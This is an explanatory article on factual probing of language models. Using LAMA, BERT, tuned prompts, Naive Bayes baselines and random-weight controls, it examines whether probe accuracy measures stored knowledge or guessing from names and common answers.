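# Do factual probes measure stored knowledge? Simple baselines and the interpretation of probing accuracy

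## How factual probes work and what their scores were taken to show

A factual probe tests whether a language model has learned a particular fact. Language models are neural networks that are first trained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. During this stage, called pre-training, they also learn a good deal about the world. Given the words "Dante was born in", a capable model will usually continue with "Florence". Since 2019, researchers have used thousands of prompts like this to measure how much a model learned from its training text and to compare models.

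Answers to factual questions follow patterns, and a predictor that uses them can get many questions right without having learned the facts. For example, people with Italian names tend to come from Italy, and in one widely used set of questions about which continent a place lies on, 72% of the answers are Antarctica. A probe's accuracy can therefore reflect both *stored facts* and *heuristics*. A stored fact is an association about one particular entity, learned in pre-training, that nobody could infer from the entity's name or from how common each answer is. A heuristic is a rule that often gives the right answer without any such association.

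Factual probes represent each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). The format comes from knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which store facts this way and answer queries by lookup. A probe gives the model the subject and relation, and the model has to supply the object.

### Three ways to ask for Dante's birthplace

The simplest probe is a fixed cloze prompt, a sentence with a blank. A researcher writes one template per relation, such as "X was born in ___", and replaces X with a subject such as Dante. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the most probable word counts as its answer. The probe needs no training data and doesn't change the model. It suits masked language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, because they are trained to fill in hidden words in sentences.

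Tuning a prompt also leaves the model unchanged, but it uses a set of training facts (other people and their birthplaces) to choose the prompt. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected candidate wordings from Wikipedia and from paraphrases, and kept those that got the most training facts right. AutoPrompt (2020) searched for any string of words that worked, even if it made no sense; its prompt for citizenship contains the words "badminton pieces internationally representing". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, used vectors instead of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, places a few free vectors between "Dante" and the blank, and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model gives high probability to the right birthplaces of the people in the training set. Dante is not among those people, so the question about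 him is still a test.

A classifier can be trained to predict a fact from a model's hidden states, without the model having to answer a question. Hidden states, or activations, are the vectors that a network computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it reads a sentence. The researcher records the vectors for many people, trains a classifier to predict birthplace from them, and then applies it to the vector for Dante. If the classifier returns Florence, and does as well for other people it was not trained on, birthplace is *decodable* from the hidden states. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, define a probe of this kind as a supervised model that finds the best mapping from a system's activations to features defined independently of the system.

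A recent variant scores whole answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave three open models a question together with a candidate answer, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. For Dante's birthplace, Florence should outscore Rome, Milan and every other plausible city. Knowledge under this definition depends on the scoring method. The classifier's scores gave on average 40% more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues also restricted the test to relations they judged hard to guess, such as spouse and author.

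### LAMA

The benchmark that started this line of work is LAMA, short for LAnguage Model Analysis. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, defined knowing a fact as success at a cloze prompt: a model knows where Dante was born if it can fill the blank with Florence. They drew their facts from four sources:

- Google-RE, with 5,527 facts about when and where people were born and where they died
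- T-REx, a set of Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text, with 41 relations, up to 1,000 facts for each and 34,039 in all
- ConceptNet, with 11,458 items of common sense ("Ravens can ___")
- SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, from which they rewrote 305 questions as sentences with a blank

Later studies mostly used the T-REx part alone, and the LAMA scores below refer to it unless they name another source.

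Every answer in LAMA has to be a single token. Petroni and colleagues imposed this rule because generating longer answers involves extra settings that would obscure what was being measured. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) calculate in *BEAR* that the rule would exclude 32% of the names of UN member states for one common version of BERT, which splits even "Togo" into two tokens. All the models in the 2019 study chose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, so that a model with a small vocabulary had no advantage.

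The score is top-1 accuracy, the share of a relation's facts for which the model's most probable token is the right object. LAMA computes this for each relation and then takes the unweighted mean over the 41 relations, so "member of", with 225 facts, counts as much as relations with nearly a thousand. Two of the relations are one-to-one (1-1), "capital" and "capital of". Twenty-three are many-to-one (N-1), where many subjects can share an object, as many people share a birthplace. The other sixteen are many-to-many (N-M), such as "shares border with".

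BERT-base, the smaller of the two BERT models, scored 31.1%, and BERT-large scored 32.3%. ELMo, a slightly older kind of language model, stayed below 8%. Attention focused on the comparison with a conventional system for extracting facts from text. Petroni and colleagues gave that system the sentences that stated the test facts, plus an oracle for matching names to entities, and it reached 33.8%. BERT had come close without this help, and a number of researchers began to ask whether a language model could replace a knowledge base. Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) argued in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that it could not, because language models cannot separate facts from correlations. When they asked GPT-3 which awards Alan Turing had won, its top answer was the Turing Award, which he never won.

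LAMA and BERT are dated, but the same kind of test is still used on newer models, and its scores are usually interpreted the same way. On BEAR, a successor to LAMA that balances the answers and ranks complete sentences, BERT-base gets 18.4% and Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023, gets 66.9%, against 4.7% for random choice. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) credit LAMA with pioneering the field and run BEAR on open models of up to 12 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of BERT-base.

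### Accuracy as a lower bound

Petroni and colleagues read LAMA accuracy as a lower bound on how much factual knowledge a model stores. They had found that changing the template improved or worsened results for some relations, so a wrong answer might be due to the template's wording. They compared this to a knowledge base that stores a relation as "works-For" and returns nothing when a user queries "is-working-for", even though it contains the fact.

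Probe scores were taken as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a model can fail a prompt on account of its wording. LAMA's own template for citizenship is "X is ___ citizen", and with it BERT-base gets 0.0% of the facts right. The template calls for an adjective, but the answer key lists countries; for Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT answers "Danish". The same model gets 41.5% with "X is a citizen of ___", so the difference comes from the wording. Jiang and colleagues looked for better wordings to tighten the bound, and raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1% with one prompt per relation and to 39.6% with a weighted combination of several. This interpretation of the scores became standard. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, gives the working assumption as "better performance implies more pretrained knowledge", and *MALAMUTE*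 (2024), which counts more than 80 cloze datasets, still describes the method as measuring a lower bound.

The argument accounts for errors in only one direction, and a little bookkeeping makes the gap visible. Let S be the number of test facts that the model has stored, M the number of those that it nevertheless gets wrong, and G the number of right answers it gives with no stored fact behind them. Then

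correct answers = S − M + G.

The count of correct answers is a lower bound on S only if G is no larger than M. Bad prompts make M large, as Petroni and colleagues pointed out, but we can't determine M or G from the score alone. A tuned prompt may raise the score by recovering more stored facts, which lowers M, or by improving the system's guesses, which raises G. In *Give Me the Facts!*, a 2023 survey of the field, Youssef, Koraş and colleagues still called it unclear whether the gains from tuned prompts came from new knowledge leaking into the model.

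Treating G as negligible assumes that facts about other entities don't help predict a fact about a given entity, a premise Zhong and colleagues stated explicitly. In their example, learning that Dante came from Florence should not help someone say where John Donne came from. The premise concerns facts of the *same* relation. Everyone accepts that one can infer Barack Obama's nationality from his birthplace, Honolulu, and the fact that Honolulu is in the United States; the question is whether a list of other people's nationalities would help. Zhong and colleagues found that it often does, and that even a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-counting method with no language model in it, gets many LAMA facts right.

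Tuned prompts and hidden-state classifiers can pick up regularities of this kind from the facts they are trained on. A fixed cloze prompt has no training facts, but the model it queries was trained on millions of sentences about other people and places, and may have absorbed the same regularities from them. Petroni and colleagues raised a similar concern, cautioning that BERT's good results on Google-RE did not mean it had succeeded "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which objects tend to occur near which subjects. Co-occurrence is an ambiguous case, though. If BERT links Dante to Florence because the two names often appear together, it has still stored an association about Dante, even if it does not encode what being born somewhere involves.

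### The majority baseline

The majority baseline is the simplest way to score without stored facts. For each relation, it gives the most frequent object as the answer for every subject, such as French for every native language or Antarctica for every continent. Its reported score is 22.0% or 17.3%, depending on how it is calculated.

The 22.0% comes from the test facts. Petroni and colleagues found the most common object for each relation in the test data and always predicted it. They describe the result, 22.03% before rounding, as an upper bound for any method that never varies its answer within a relation. Jiang and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues report the same 22.0%. The 17.3% is the score of a *class prior*, the frequency of each object for a relation regardless of the subject. Zhong and colleagues estimated these frequencies from a separate set of Wikidata facts with no overlap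 with LAMA, then predicted the most common object for each relation on the LAMA facts, so a predictor could achieve this score without having seen the test answers.

| Relations | Number | Commonest answer in the test facts | Commonest answer in separate training facts | BERT-base, manual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| N-1 | 23 | 23.9% | 23.2% | 32.4% |
| N-M | 16 | 22.0% | 11.0% | 24.7% |
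| All | 41 | 22.0% | 17.3% | 31.1% |

Nearly all of the difference between the two baselines comes from the many-to-many relations, where the score halves if the most common object is taken from the training facts instead of the test facts. For many of these relations, the most common object in the training facts must not have been the most common in the test facts. For many-to-one relations, the choice of set makes little difference.

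BERT-base's score of 31.1% looks much less impressive beside the 22.0% obtained by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The nine-point difference does not measure BERT's knowledge, however, because BERT did not default to the most common answer when it lacked a fact. On the continent questions, it scored 25.4%, while answering "Antarctica" every time would have scored 72%.

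The average also hides large differences between relations. On one-to-one relations, such as capitals, BERT scores 68.0% and the baseline 1.8%, because hardly any two subjects share a capital and a constant answer is almost always wrong. On many-to-many relations, such as borders and occupations, BERT is less than three points above the baseline. Capitals are therefore much better evidence of stored facts, although some of the prompts give away the answer. Zhong and colleagues cite "The capital of Sarajevo Canton is Sarajevo".

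Jiang and colleagues tried to keep common answers from dominating the metric. They computed accuracy separately for each distinct object and averaged the results, so that French counts no more than any other language. The majority baseline then falls to 2.2%, while BERT-base falls only to 22.8%. BERT's correct answers must therefore cover many different objects, which is good evidence that it doesn't merely repeat common answers. This is not evidence against subtler heuristics, because a predictor that guesses an Italian city from an Italian name and a Polish city from a Polish one would also give many different answers.

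### What a right answer can support

Suppose a probe returns Florence for Dante. Someone might take this to support any of three claims:

- the model outputs the right answer
- the model holds an association between Dante in particular and Florence
- the model uses that association when it answers

A cloze prompt tests a model's output directly, and accuracy is the right measure for claims about that output. People who want a model to answer trivia questions may need no other measure.

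"Stored knowledge" usually refers to the claim about an association, and a single right answer is weak evidence for that claim. One LAMA item is about the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. BERT-large's five most probable answers were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna, and the log probabilities of Rome and Florence were equal to one decimal place. The right answer is Florence, but Rome ranked first, so the item counted as a failure. If Florence had ranked first, the item would have counted as a known fact, even though the list looks much more like knowledge that Conti was Italian than knowledge of where in Italy he was born.

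*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) reports a more systematic check, using prompts that hid the subject as well as the object, such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of answers to these prompts correlated at above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was present. The paper's term for this is "guided guessing". In these relations, the prompt can produce much of the pattern of answers without naming an entity. But the correlation is across a whole relation, so the subject could still decide individual answers, and the finding does not show that BERT had stored nothing. Zhong and colleagues also could not determine what produced a given answer, because many facts are predictable from the class prior, from words in the subject's name or from real information about the entity, and their tests could not separate these sources.

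Hidden-state classifiers separate the claims in another way, because they bypass the output. In 9% of the questions in Gekhman and colleagues' study, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. If the classifier is reading a stored fact in these cases, the model holds the association but does not use it to answer. Conversely, a classifier may find information that the network never uses. Neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina", because a good enough classifier could identify objects from retinal activity, although nobody thinks that the retina recognises objects. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial networks in which probes decoded a property that was irrelevant to the task and that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

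Even high accuracy cannot show that a model uses a stored fact to answer. To test that, researchers would need to find the pattern of activity that carries the birthplace, remove or alter it, and see whether the model stops answering "Florence". *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that recall, heuristics and guesswork activate distinct mechanisms in the model, even when they produce the same word.

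## Predicting facts from other facts with no language model

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) left out the language model to test the premise that facts about other entities don't help predict a given fact. They fitted two simple classifiers to the Wikidata facts that the AutoPrompt team had gathered for tuning prompts, about 1,000 per relation with no overlap with LAMA, and scored both on LAMA. The training data contained only subjects' names and their objects, so a correct answer about Dante's birthplace could come only from other people's names and birthplaces.

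### The class prior and Naive Bayes

For a relation r, the class-prior classifier always gives the object o that is most frequent in the training facts:

answer = the o with the highest P(o | r)

Naive Bayes starts from the same prior and adjusts it for the words in the subject's name. If the name s consists of the tokens w₁, …, wₙ, each object gets the score

P(o | s, r) ∝ P(o | r) × P(w₁ | o) × … × P(wₙ | o)

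with

P(w | o) = (count(o, w) + 1) / Σᵥ (count(o, v) + 1)

Here count(o, w) is the number of times w occurs in the names of training subjects whose object is o, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Adding one to each count, called add-one smoothing, prevents a single token that never occurred with an object from reducing that object's score to zero. The paper prints the factor as P(o | w), but its denominator sums over words, so the quantity is P(w | o), as Naive Bayes requires. The method is "naive" because it treats the tokens of a name as independent given the object, and it ignores their order.

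A toy example shows how a name can overturn the prior. Suppose the training facts for "manufacturer" cover ten cars, six named "Honda" plus a model and four named "BMW" plus a model. Each model is a different single token, so there are 12 distinct tokens. A new car is named "BMW" plus a model token that is not in the training facts and is ignored here.

| Maker | Prior | P("BMW" given the maker) | Score |
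|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4/10 = 0.4 | (4 + 1) / (8 + 12) = 5/20 | 0.100 |
| Honda | 6/10 = 0.6 | (0 + 1) / (12 + 12) = 1/24 | 0.025 |

The class prior alone would answer Honda. Naive Bayes prefers BMW by four to one, although it has no information about this particular car.

The real classifier also got the BMW E9 right, but it predicted Honda for the Porsche Cayenne. Naive Bayes does not compare the spelling of the name with the spelling of the answer, so it can connect the word "Porsche" in a car's name with the answer Porsche only if the training facts contain enough cars of that make. Some of its other mistakes are cruder, such as predicting that Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is in Antarctica and that "edible mushroom" is a subclass of protein.

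### How many facts the classifiers got right

Even so, Naive Bayes got 24.6% of LAMA right, against 17.3% for the class prior and 31.1% for BERT-base with LAMA's own prompts.

| Relations | Class prior | Naive Bayes | BERT-base, manual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 31.1% |
| 1-1 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 68.0% |
| N-1 | 23.2% | 28.6% | 32.4% |
| N-M | 11.0% | 21.8% | 24.7% |
| "member of" (N-M) | 2.2% | 59.6% | 67.1% |
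| "manufacturer" (N-1) | 8.9% | 62.0% | 85.5% |

The last two rows are the relations that Zhong and colleagues singled out. "Member of" has 225 facts, and many of the subjects are national football associations. The classifier appears to have learned that anything with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, belongs to FIFA. This raises its number of correct answers from about 5 to about 134. For "manufacturer", it learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala and BMW makes the BMW M Coupe, as in the toy example.

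These two relations also account for more than a third of Naive Bayes's average gain over the class prior. LAMA gives every relation equal weight, so their gains of 57 and 53 points contribute 2.7 of the 7.3 points. Without "member of", the average gain on the many-to-many relations falls from 10.8 points to 7.7, and without "manufacturer", the gain on the many-to-one relations falls from 5.4 to 3.2. Names still help in the remaining relations, but much less.

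The classifiers predict almost no one-to-one facts correctly, so the premise that other facts don't help holds for capitals. It nearly holds for a few many-to-many relations too. Zhong and colleagues used three predictors, including Naive Bayes, to separate easy facts from hard ones, and together these correctly predicted only 18 of 996 diplomatic relations and 35 of 920 shared borders. The premise is false for native languages, manufacturers and many other relations.

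### Where the strong priors come from

The class prior does well because some relations have one dominant answer. In LAMA, French is the answer for 60% of native-language facts, Antarctica for 72% of continent facts, jazz for about 55% of musical-genre facts, and midfielder for about 42% of playing-position facts. Seven of the 41 relations supply roughly half of the class prior's average score. The skew extends beyond the most common answer. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* reports that the five most common objects for each relation cover 48% of its facts on average.

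These proportions mostly reflect what Wikidata contains and how researchers sampled it. Wiland and colleagues trace the Antarctic answers to random sampling, which gives an obscure entry the same chance of being chosen as a famous one. Wikidata has entries for many small islands off Antarctica, such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, which few texts other than encyclopedias are likely to mention. LAMA's rule that every answer be a single token may have added to the imbalance. *DLAMA* (2023), which examines cultural bias in factual benchmarks, reports that for most relations more than half of the facts involve one of 21 Western countries. It also reports that the share is higher in LAMA than in the T-REx data LAMA came from, and suggests the token rule as a possible cause.

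A larger sample does not remove the skew. In *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) drew over 3.9 million random facts from Wikidata for the same 41 relations and kept answers of any length. The answers were, if anything, more concentrated than in LAMA. Their average entropy, which is lower when fewer objects dominate, was 0.67, compared with 0.76 for LAMA. Always giving the most common answer achieved an average precision of 0.18, close to the class prior's 17.3% on LAMA. Part of the skew must reflect the world, where a few languages and countries account for a large share of films and people, but this does not explain the skew toward Antarctica.

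### Guessable is not the same as guessed

Naive Bayes shows that it is possible to get a fact right without having learned it, but the total scores don't show whether BERT did so. The 6.5-point gap between Naive Bayes and BERT also doesn't measure how many facts BERT has stored. The two may be right about different facts, so the share that BERT gets right and Naive Bayes gets wrong could be anywhere from 6.5% to 31.1%. BERT may also have stored facts that both get right, because many well-known people have names typical of their country.

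BERT does not exploit Wikidata's priors when given LAMA's own prompts, as its low score on the continent questions suggested. It gets 0.8% of the genres right, while always giving the most common answer would get about 55%. The corresponding figures are 0.6% and about 54% for religions, and 0.5% and about 42% for playing positions. BERT's pre-training text was not a random sample of Wikidata, so it had little opportunity to learn that most of the benchmark's musicians play jazz.

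Names are different, because a model can learn from ordinary text that people with Italian names are often Italian. BERT's mistakes are more informative here than its right answers. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists BERT's answers for the native languages of five French-speaking actors. BERT answers French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, English for Annick Alane and Albanian for Orane Demazis. A model that had stored these facts would not make such mistakes, but one that guessed from the name could easily make most of them. Five examples can't show how often this kind of guessing happens, and later work tried to measure it with test sets that filter out revealing names.

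The classifiers' failures are weaker evidence than their successes. Naive Bayes cannot copy "Porsche" from the question into the answer, and it cannot detect that two different surnames might both be Norwegian. BERT may be able to do both, so a fact that Naive Bayes gets wrong could still be easy for BERT to guess. Zhong and colleagues decline to conclude that the facts their predictors missed are unpredictable.

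### Does a good guess count as knowledge?

One reply is that using such correlations is legitimate. Someone who hears the name Ghana Football Association and says that it belongs to FIFA has made a sensible inference, which shows some knowledge of football and of names. On this view, a language model should get credit for making the same inference.

Work by Veseli and colleagues offers some practical support for this view. They used BERT to predict facts missing from Wikidata and had people check the predictions. For native language, they estimate that BERT could extend Wikidata from 260,000 facts to 5.8 million, with 82% of its answers correct. They also report that predictions can be good for relations where few of the facts were stated directly in BERT's training text. This ability is useful for filling gaps in a database, wherever the answers come from. But they note that Wikidata generally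 discourages statistical inference. A database that infers people's languages from their names will also be systematically wrong about people like Ceccaldi.

Poerner and colleagues take the opposite view of the word "know". They imagine a quiz contestant who correctly says that Jean Marais's native language is French, then wrongly says that Ceccaldi's is Italian. The first answer is impressive until the second shows that both were guesses based on the names. The contestant scored 50%, but they doubt that the contestant *knew* even the answer about Marais.

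Philosophy does not settle the matter. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, translate five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions on language models. Three of the accounts show how far the verdict on the contestant's first answer depends on the definition:

- If knowledge is justified true belief, a French first name is some justification, so the answer might pass.
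- If knowledge is a true belief that leads to other correct and relevant predictions, it might also pass, since someone who takes Marais for a native French speaker will probably guess his nationality correctly too.
- If knowledge has to come from intellectual virtue, meaning that the person succeeds because of a sound effort to reach the truth, it is doubtful. Fierro and colleagues describe a model that predicts a fact without using critical parts of the input as guessing, and so as acting "unvirtuously".

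They also surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, and the two groups preferred different definitions.

The reply is right that these classifiers have learned something, but the value of what they learned depends on the regularity. The rule about FIFA is close to a general truth about football associations. The link between Jean and French is a real tendency with many exceptions. The rule that places are in Antarctica is false, and it works only because of how the benchmark's facts were sampled. The defence that the classifiers are making sensible inferences therefore applies to the football rule and perhaps to the names, but not to the Antarctic answers.

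Even a good inference shows only knowledge about names or kinds of organisation, whereas researchers read LAMA scores as a count of facts about individual entities. Calling good guesses knowledge would also make comparisons between models harder to interpret, since one model could outscore another by guessing better from names without having learned more about any entity.

The issue still affects the choice of test questions for newer models. Gekhman and colleagues included "manufacturer" among their hard-to-guess relations, although Naive Bayes gets 62% of LAMA's manufacturers right. That figure may not apply to their questions, which they took from another dataset, EntityQuestions, and filtered. Fitting a Naive Bayes classifier to their training questions would be an easy way to check. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) controls for names more directly. Its method searches training text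 to find names that a model has never encountered, picks ones that resemble the name of a known entity, and substitutes them in the prompt. The model should treat the two names alike if it relies on their form, but not if it recalls facts about the entity.

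## Prompts tuned on a network that knows nothing

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt tune their prompts on the same facts that Naive Bayes was trained on to answer a quarter of LAMA. A tuned prompt could learn from those facts too, but researchers who tuned prompts credited the higher scores to the model because a prompt is only a handful of words or vectors and the language model does not change. Zhong and colleagues checked this by tuning prompts for networks with random weights, which store no facts.

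### How the tuning works

Jiang and colleagues chose prompts from a collection of ordinary phrases they called LPAQA (LM Prompt And Query Archive). They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words in between, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "X was born in Y". In sentences like "The capital of France is Paris", the important words come before both names, so they used a parser to find the phrase that links the names. They also paraphrased prompts by machine-translating them into German and back. They then picked the prompt that did best on the training facts. For the weighted combination, they computed a weighted sum of the candidates' log probabilities, with weights chosen to make the right answers to the training facts as probable as possible.

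AutoPrompt drops the requirement that a prompt make sense. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, put five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, the same ones for every subject of a relation. The search improves one trigger at a time:

1. Run the model on a batch of training facts, and compute the gradient of the log probability of the right objects with respect to the trigger's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input.
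2. For every word in the vocabulary, estimate the effect of putting it in the trigger's place, by taking the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient. Keep the k words with the highest estimates.
3. Try each of these k words on a second batch, and keep the one that makes the right objects most probable.
4. Repeat for many rounds, and return the prompt that did best on a set of facts held back from the search.

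OptiPrompt does not have to choose words at all, so it can use ordinary gradient descent. For a relation r, let D_r be the set of training facts, each with a subject s and an object o, and let t_r(s) be the prompt with s filled in. The method minimises the average negative log-likelihood of the right objects:

L_r = −(1/|D_r|) Σ log P(blank = o | t_r(s)), summed over all (s, o) in D_r

Training changes only the free vectors in t_r and leaves the network frozen. A prompt for BERT-base has five vectors of 768 numbers each, so training fits 3,840 numbers to 800 facts for each relation. The loss falls whether the prompt improves BERT's recall or only its guesses.

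### The gains on LAMA

Each method improved on the one before. The OptiPrompt row shows its best version, which starts from the word embeddings of LAMA's template instead of random vectors.

| Prompts for BERT-base | 1-1 | N-1 | N-M | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 68.0% | 32.4% | 24.7% | 31.1% |
| LPAQA, one prompt per relation | 65.0% | 35.9% | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 58.0% | 46.5% | 34.0% | 42.2% |
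| OptiPrompt | 59.6% | 54.1% | 40.1% | 48.6% |

Shin and colleagues reported up to 43.3% for AutoPrompt in their own evaluation and concluded that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated". They preferred prompts to hidden-state classifiers because a classifier has its own learned parameters, so it can score well on something the model doesn't encode. But a tuned prompt also has learned parameters, even when they take the form of words.

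The table gives some reason for doubt. Accuracy fell on the two capital relations, and the whole gain came from relations where subjects share objects, the ones where other facts help. Zhong and colleagues suggest a less troubling explanation for the drop, that very few prompts work well for capitals and the search tends to miss them.

The AutoPrompt results also hint that its prompts learned which answers are common in the collection that supplied their training facts. Shin and colleagues tested prompts on LAMA and on held-out facts from that collection. Manual prompts did worse on the held-out facts than on LAMA (26.4% against 31.1%), but AutoPrompt did better (45.6% against 43.3%).

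### Tuning with nothing to recall

Zhong and colleagues built two altered versions of BERT-base, adapting an idea from controls for hidden-state classifiers. In the first, they randomized all the weights. In the second, they randomized only the input embeddings and kept the other pre-trained weights. BERT also uses its input embeddings to score output words, so the second version's output layer is random too.

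They tuned AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt prompts for both versions. They also fine-tuned both, which means training all the network's weights on the same facts, to get a better estimate of how much of LAMA is predictable from the training facts. Averaging their results over the 41 relations gives these accuracies:

| What is random | Method | Accuracy | Part due to the commonest training answer |
|---|---|---|---|
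| All weights | AutoPrompt | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| All weights | OptiPrompt | 16.6% | 15.9 points |
| All weights | Fine-tuning | 21.0% | 16.1 points |
| Input embeddings | AutoPrompt | 4.0% | 3.8 points |
| Input embeddings | OptiPrompt | 20.3% | 16.0 points |
| Input embeddings | Fine-tuning | 25.8% | 15.5 points |

The class prior's 17.3% is the fair baseline because it comes from the same training facts. OptiPrompt on the fully random network scores just below that, and almost all its right answers are the relation's most common training answer, so it has in effect learned the class prior. Fine-tuning from fully random weights and OptiPrompt with random embeddings both beat 17.3%, but neither beats the 22.0% that comes from knowing the most common answers in the test set. Only fine-tuning with random embeddings beats both figures.

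In the controls that beat the class prior, the extra right answers come largely from names. After fine-tuning, the fully random network gets 70.2% of manufacturers and 56.4% of "member of" facts right, close to the Naive Bayes scores on the same relations. These two relations supply more than half of its right answers beyond the most common one. With OptiPrompt, the fully random network shows a similar pattern only for languages spoken, where it gives English for some people and French for others. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the network used the names or mixed the two answers at random.

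The network with random embeddings still has some information from pre-training in its upper layers. After fine-tuning, it gets 50.8% of "named after" facts right, against 1.6% for the fully random network, and 54.9% against 9.7% for the relation that links a law or office to its territory. In these relations, the answer is often part of the subject's name, as in "Governor of Tasmania". The trained layers can most likely still copy a token from the question into the blank without any information about what the token means.

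OptiPrompt therefore gets about a sixth of LAMA right with a model that has learned nothing. On a slightly different set of facts, Zhong and colleagues got similar accuracy, between 16.9% and 19.9%, from random versions of BERT-base, BERT-large and two later relatives of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) repeated the test on three random versions of OPT-1.3b, a next-word prediction model with about ten times as many weights as BERT-base. AutoPrompt got 0% in nearly all cases, and OptiPrompt at best retrieved the most common answer.

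Subtracting the control's 16.6% from 48.6% doesn't show that tuning added only guesses, even though the result, 32.0%, is almost exactly what manual prompts get. As with Naive Bayes, the two may be right about different facts, or BERT may have stored the ones they share. The control may also be too low, because it is hard to tune a prompt for a random network. A pre-trained network has much more structure that a prompt can use, including representations in which "jazz" is already close to other musical words.

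The controls are more useful for comparing models. OptiPrompt gets 52.7% with BERT-large and 50.8% with BERT-base, while randomly initialized versions of the two models get 19.3% and 19.9%. The larger network is no better at learning from the training facts, at least when its weights are random. Zhong and colleagues cautiously take this as a sign that BERT-large stores 1 or 2% more of LAMA's facts.

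### A prompt that always answers "bishop"

AutoPrompt's 0% on the fully random network might suggest that its prompts cannot learn from the training facts. Its behaviour on the trained model shows that they can. For the relation "position held", the search found this prompt:

"X explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___"

With this prompt, BERT answers "bishop" for every person in LAMA. About 27% of them were bishops, so the prompt scores 27.2%, compared with 8.0% for the manual template. The prompt does not distinguish one person from another, but the usual reading of these scores would be that BERT stores three times as many of these facts as the manual template revealed.

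AutoPrompt gives the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. Those answers are bishop, jazz, midfielder, politician, IBM and piano. Shin and colleagues had foreseen a version of this problem. To keep the answer out of the prompt, they barred the search from using proper nouns or any token that was a right answer in the training facts. The ban evidently did not exclude every revealing token, since "consecrated" points to a bishop almost as clearly as the word "bishop" does. In their discussion of limitations, they write that when the training data is very unbalanced, the prompts often just raise the probability of the majority answer.

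One of the prompts that Kervadec and colleagues found for OPT-1.3b, used to test which continent a place belongs to, is "X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough ___". It includes the most common answer, Antarctica, outright, and it outperforms sensible human wordings.

Even natural wording can have this effect. The manual template for "position held" is "X has the position of ___", and LPAQA's version adds only the word "a" before the blank. Zhong and colleagues report that this raises the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%.

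Another LPAQA edit shows how such a change can look like newly found knowledge. Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy on players' positions by 23.2 points by changing "plays in ___ position" to "plays at ___ position", and they took gains like this as evidence of how sensitive BERT is to wording. Zhong and colleagues broke the results down and found that the new prompt gets 56.7% of the midfielders right but only one of the 555 other players (0.2%).

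### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts to see where the gains occur. They trained three predictors on the same facts as the prompts: Naive Bayes, BERT fine-tuned from random embeddings, and BERT fine-tuned from fully random weights. A fact is easy if at least one of them predicts it correctly, and hard otherwise. There are 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

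| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt improves on the manual prompts by 34.1 points on the easy facts and by 8.7 on the hard ones. AutoPrompt improves on them by 26.7 points on the easy facts and by only 2.4 on the hard ones. For players' positions, it gets all the easy facts right and none of the hard ones, because it answers "midfielder" every time.

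The gain on the easy facts cannot count as evidence that BERT stores them, because predictors without BERT's stored knowledge got the same facts right. BERT has presumably stored some of them, though.

The gain on the hard facts is better evidence, and much of it seems to come from repairing bad templates. Nearly half of the 8.7 points comes from religion, continent, citizenship and musical genre, where LAMA's prompts get 3% or less of the hard facts right. For citizenship, where LAMA's template calls for an adjective, LPAQA's rewording alone raises the score on the hard facts from 0% to 31.9%, and OptiPrompt reaches 39.0%. Here the original argument for tuning holds up, because LAMA's wording had hidden answers that BERT could give.

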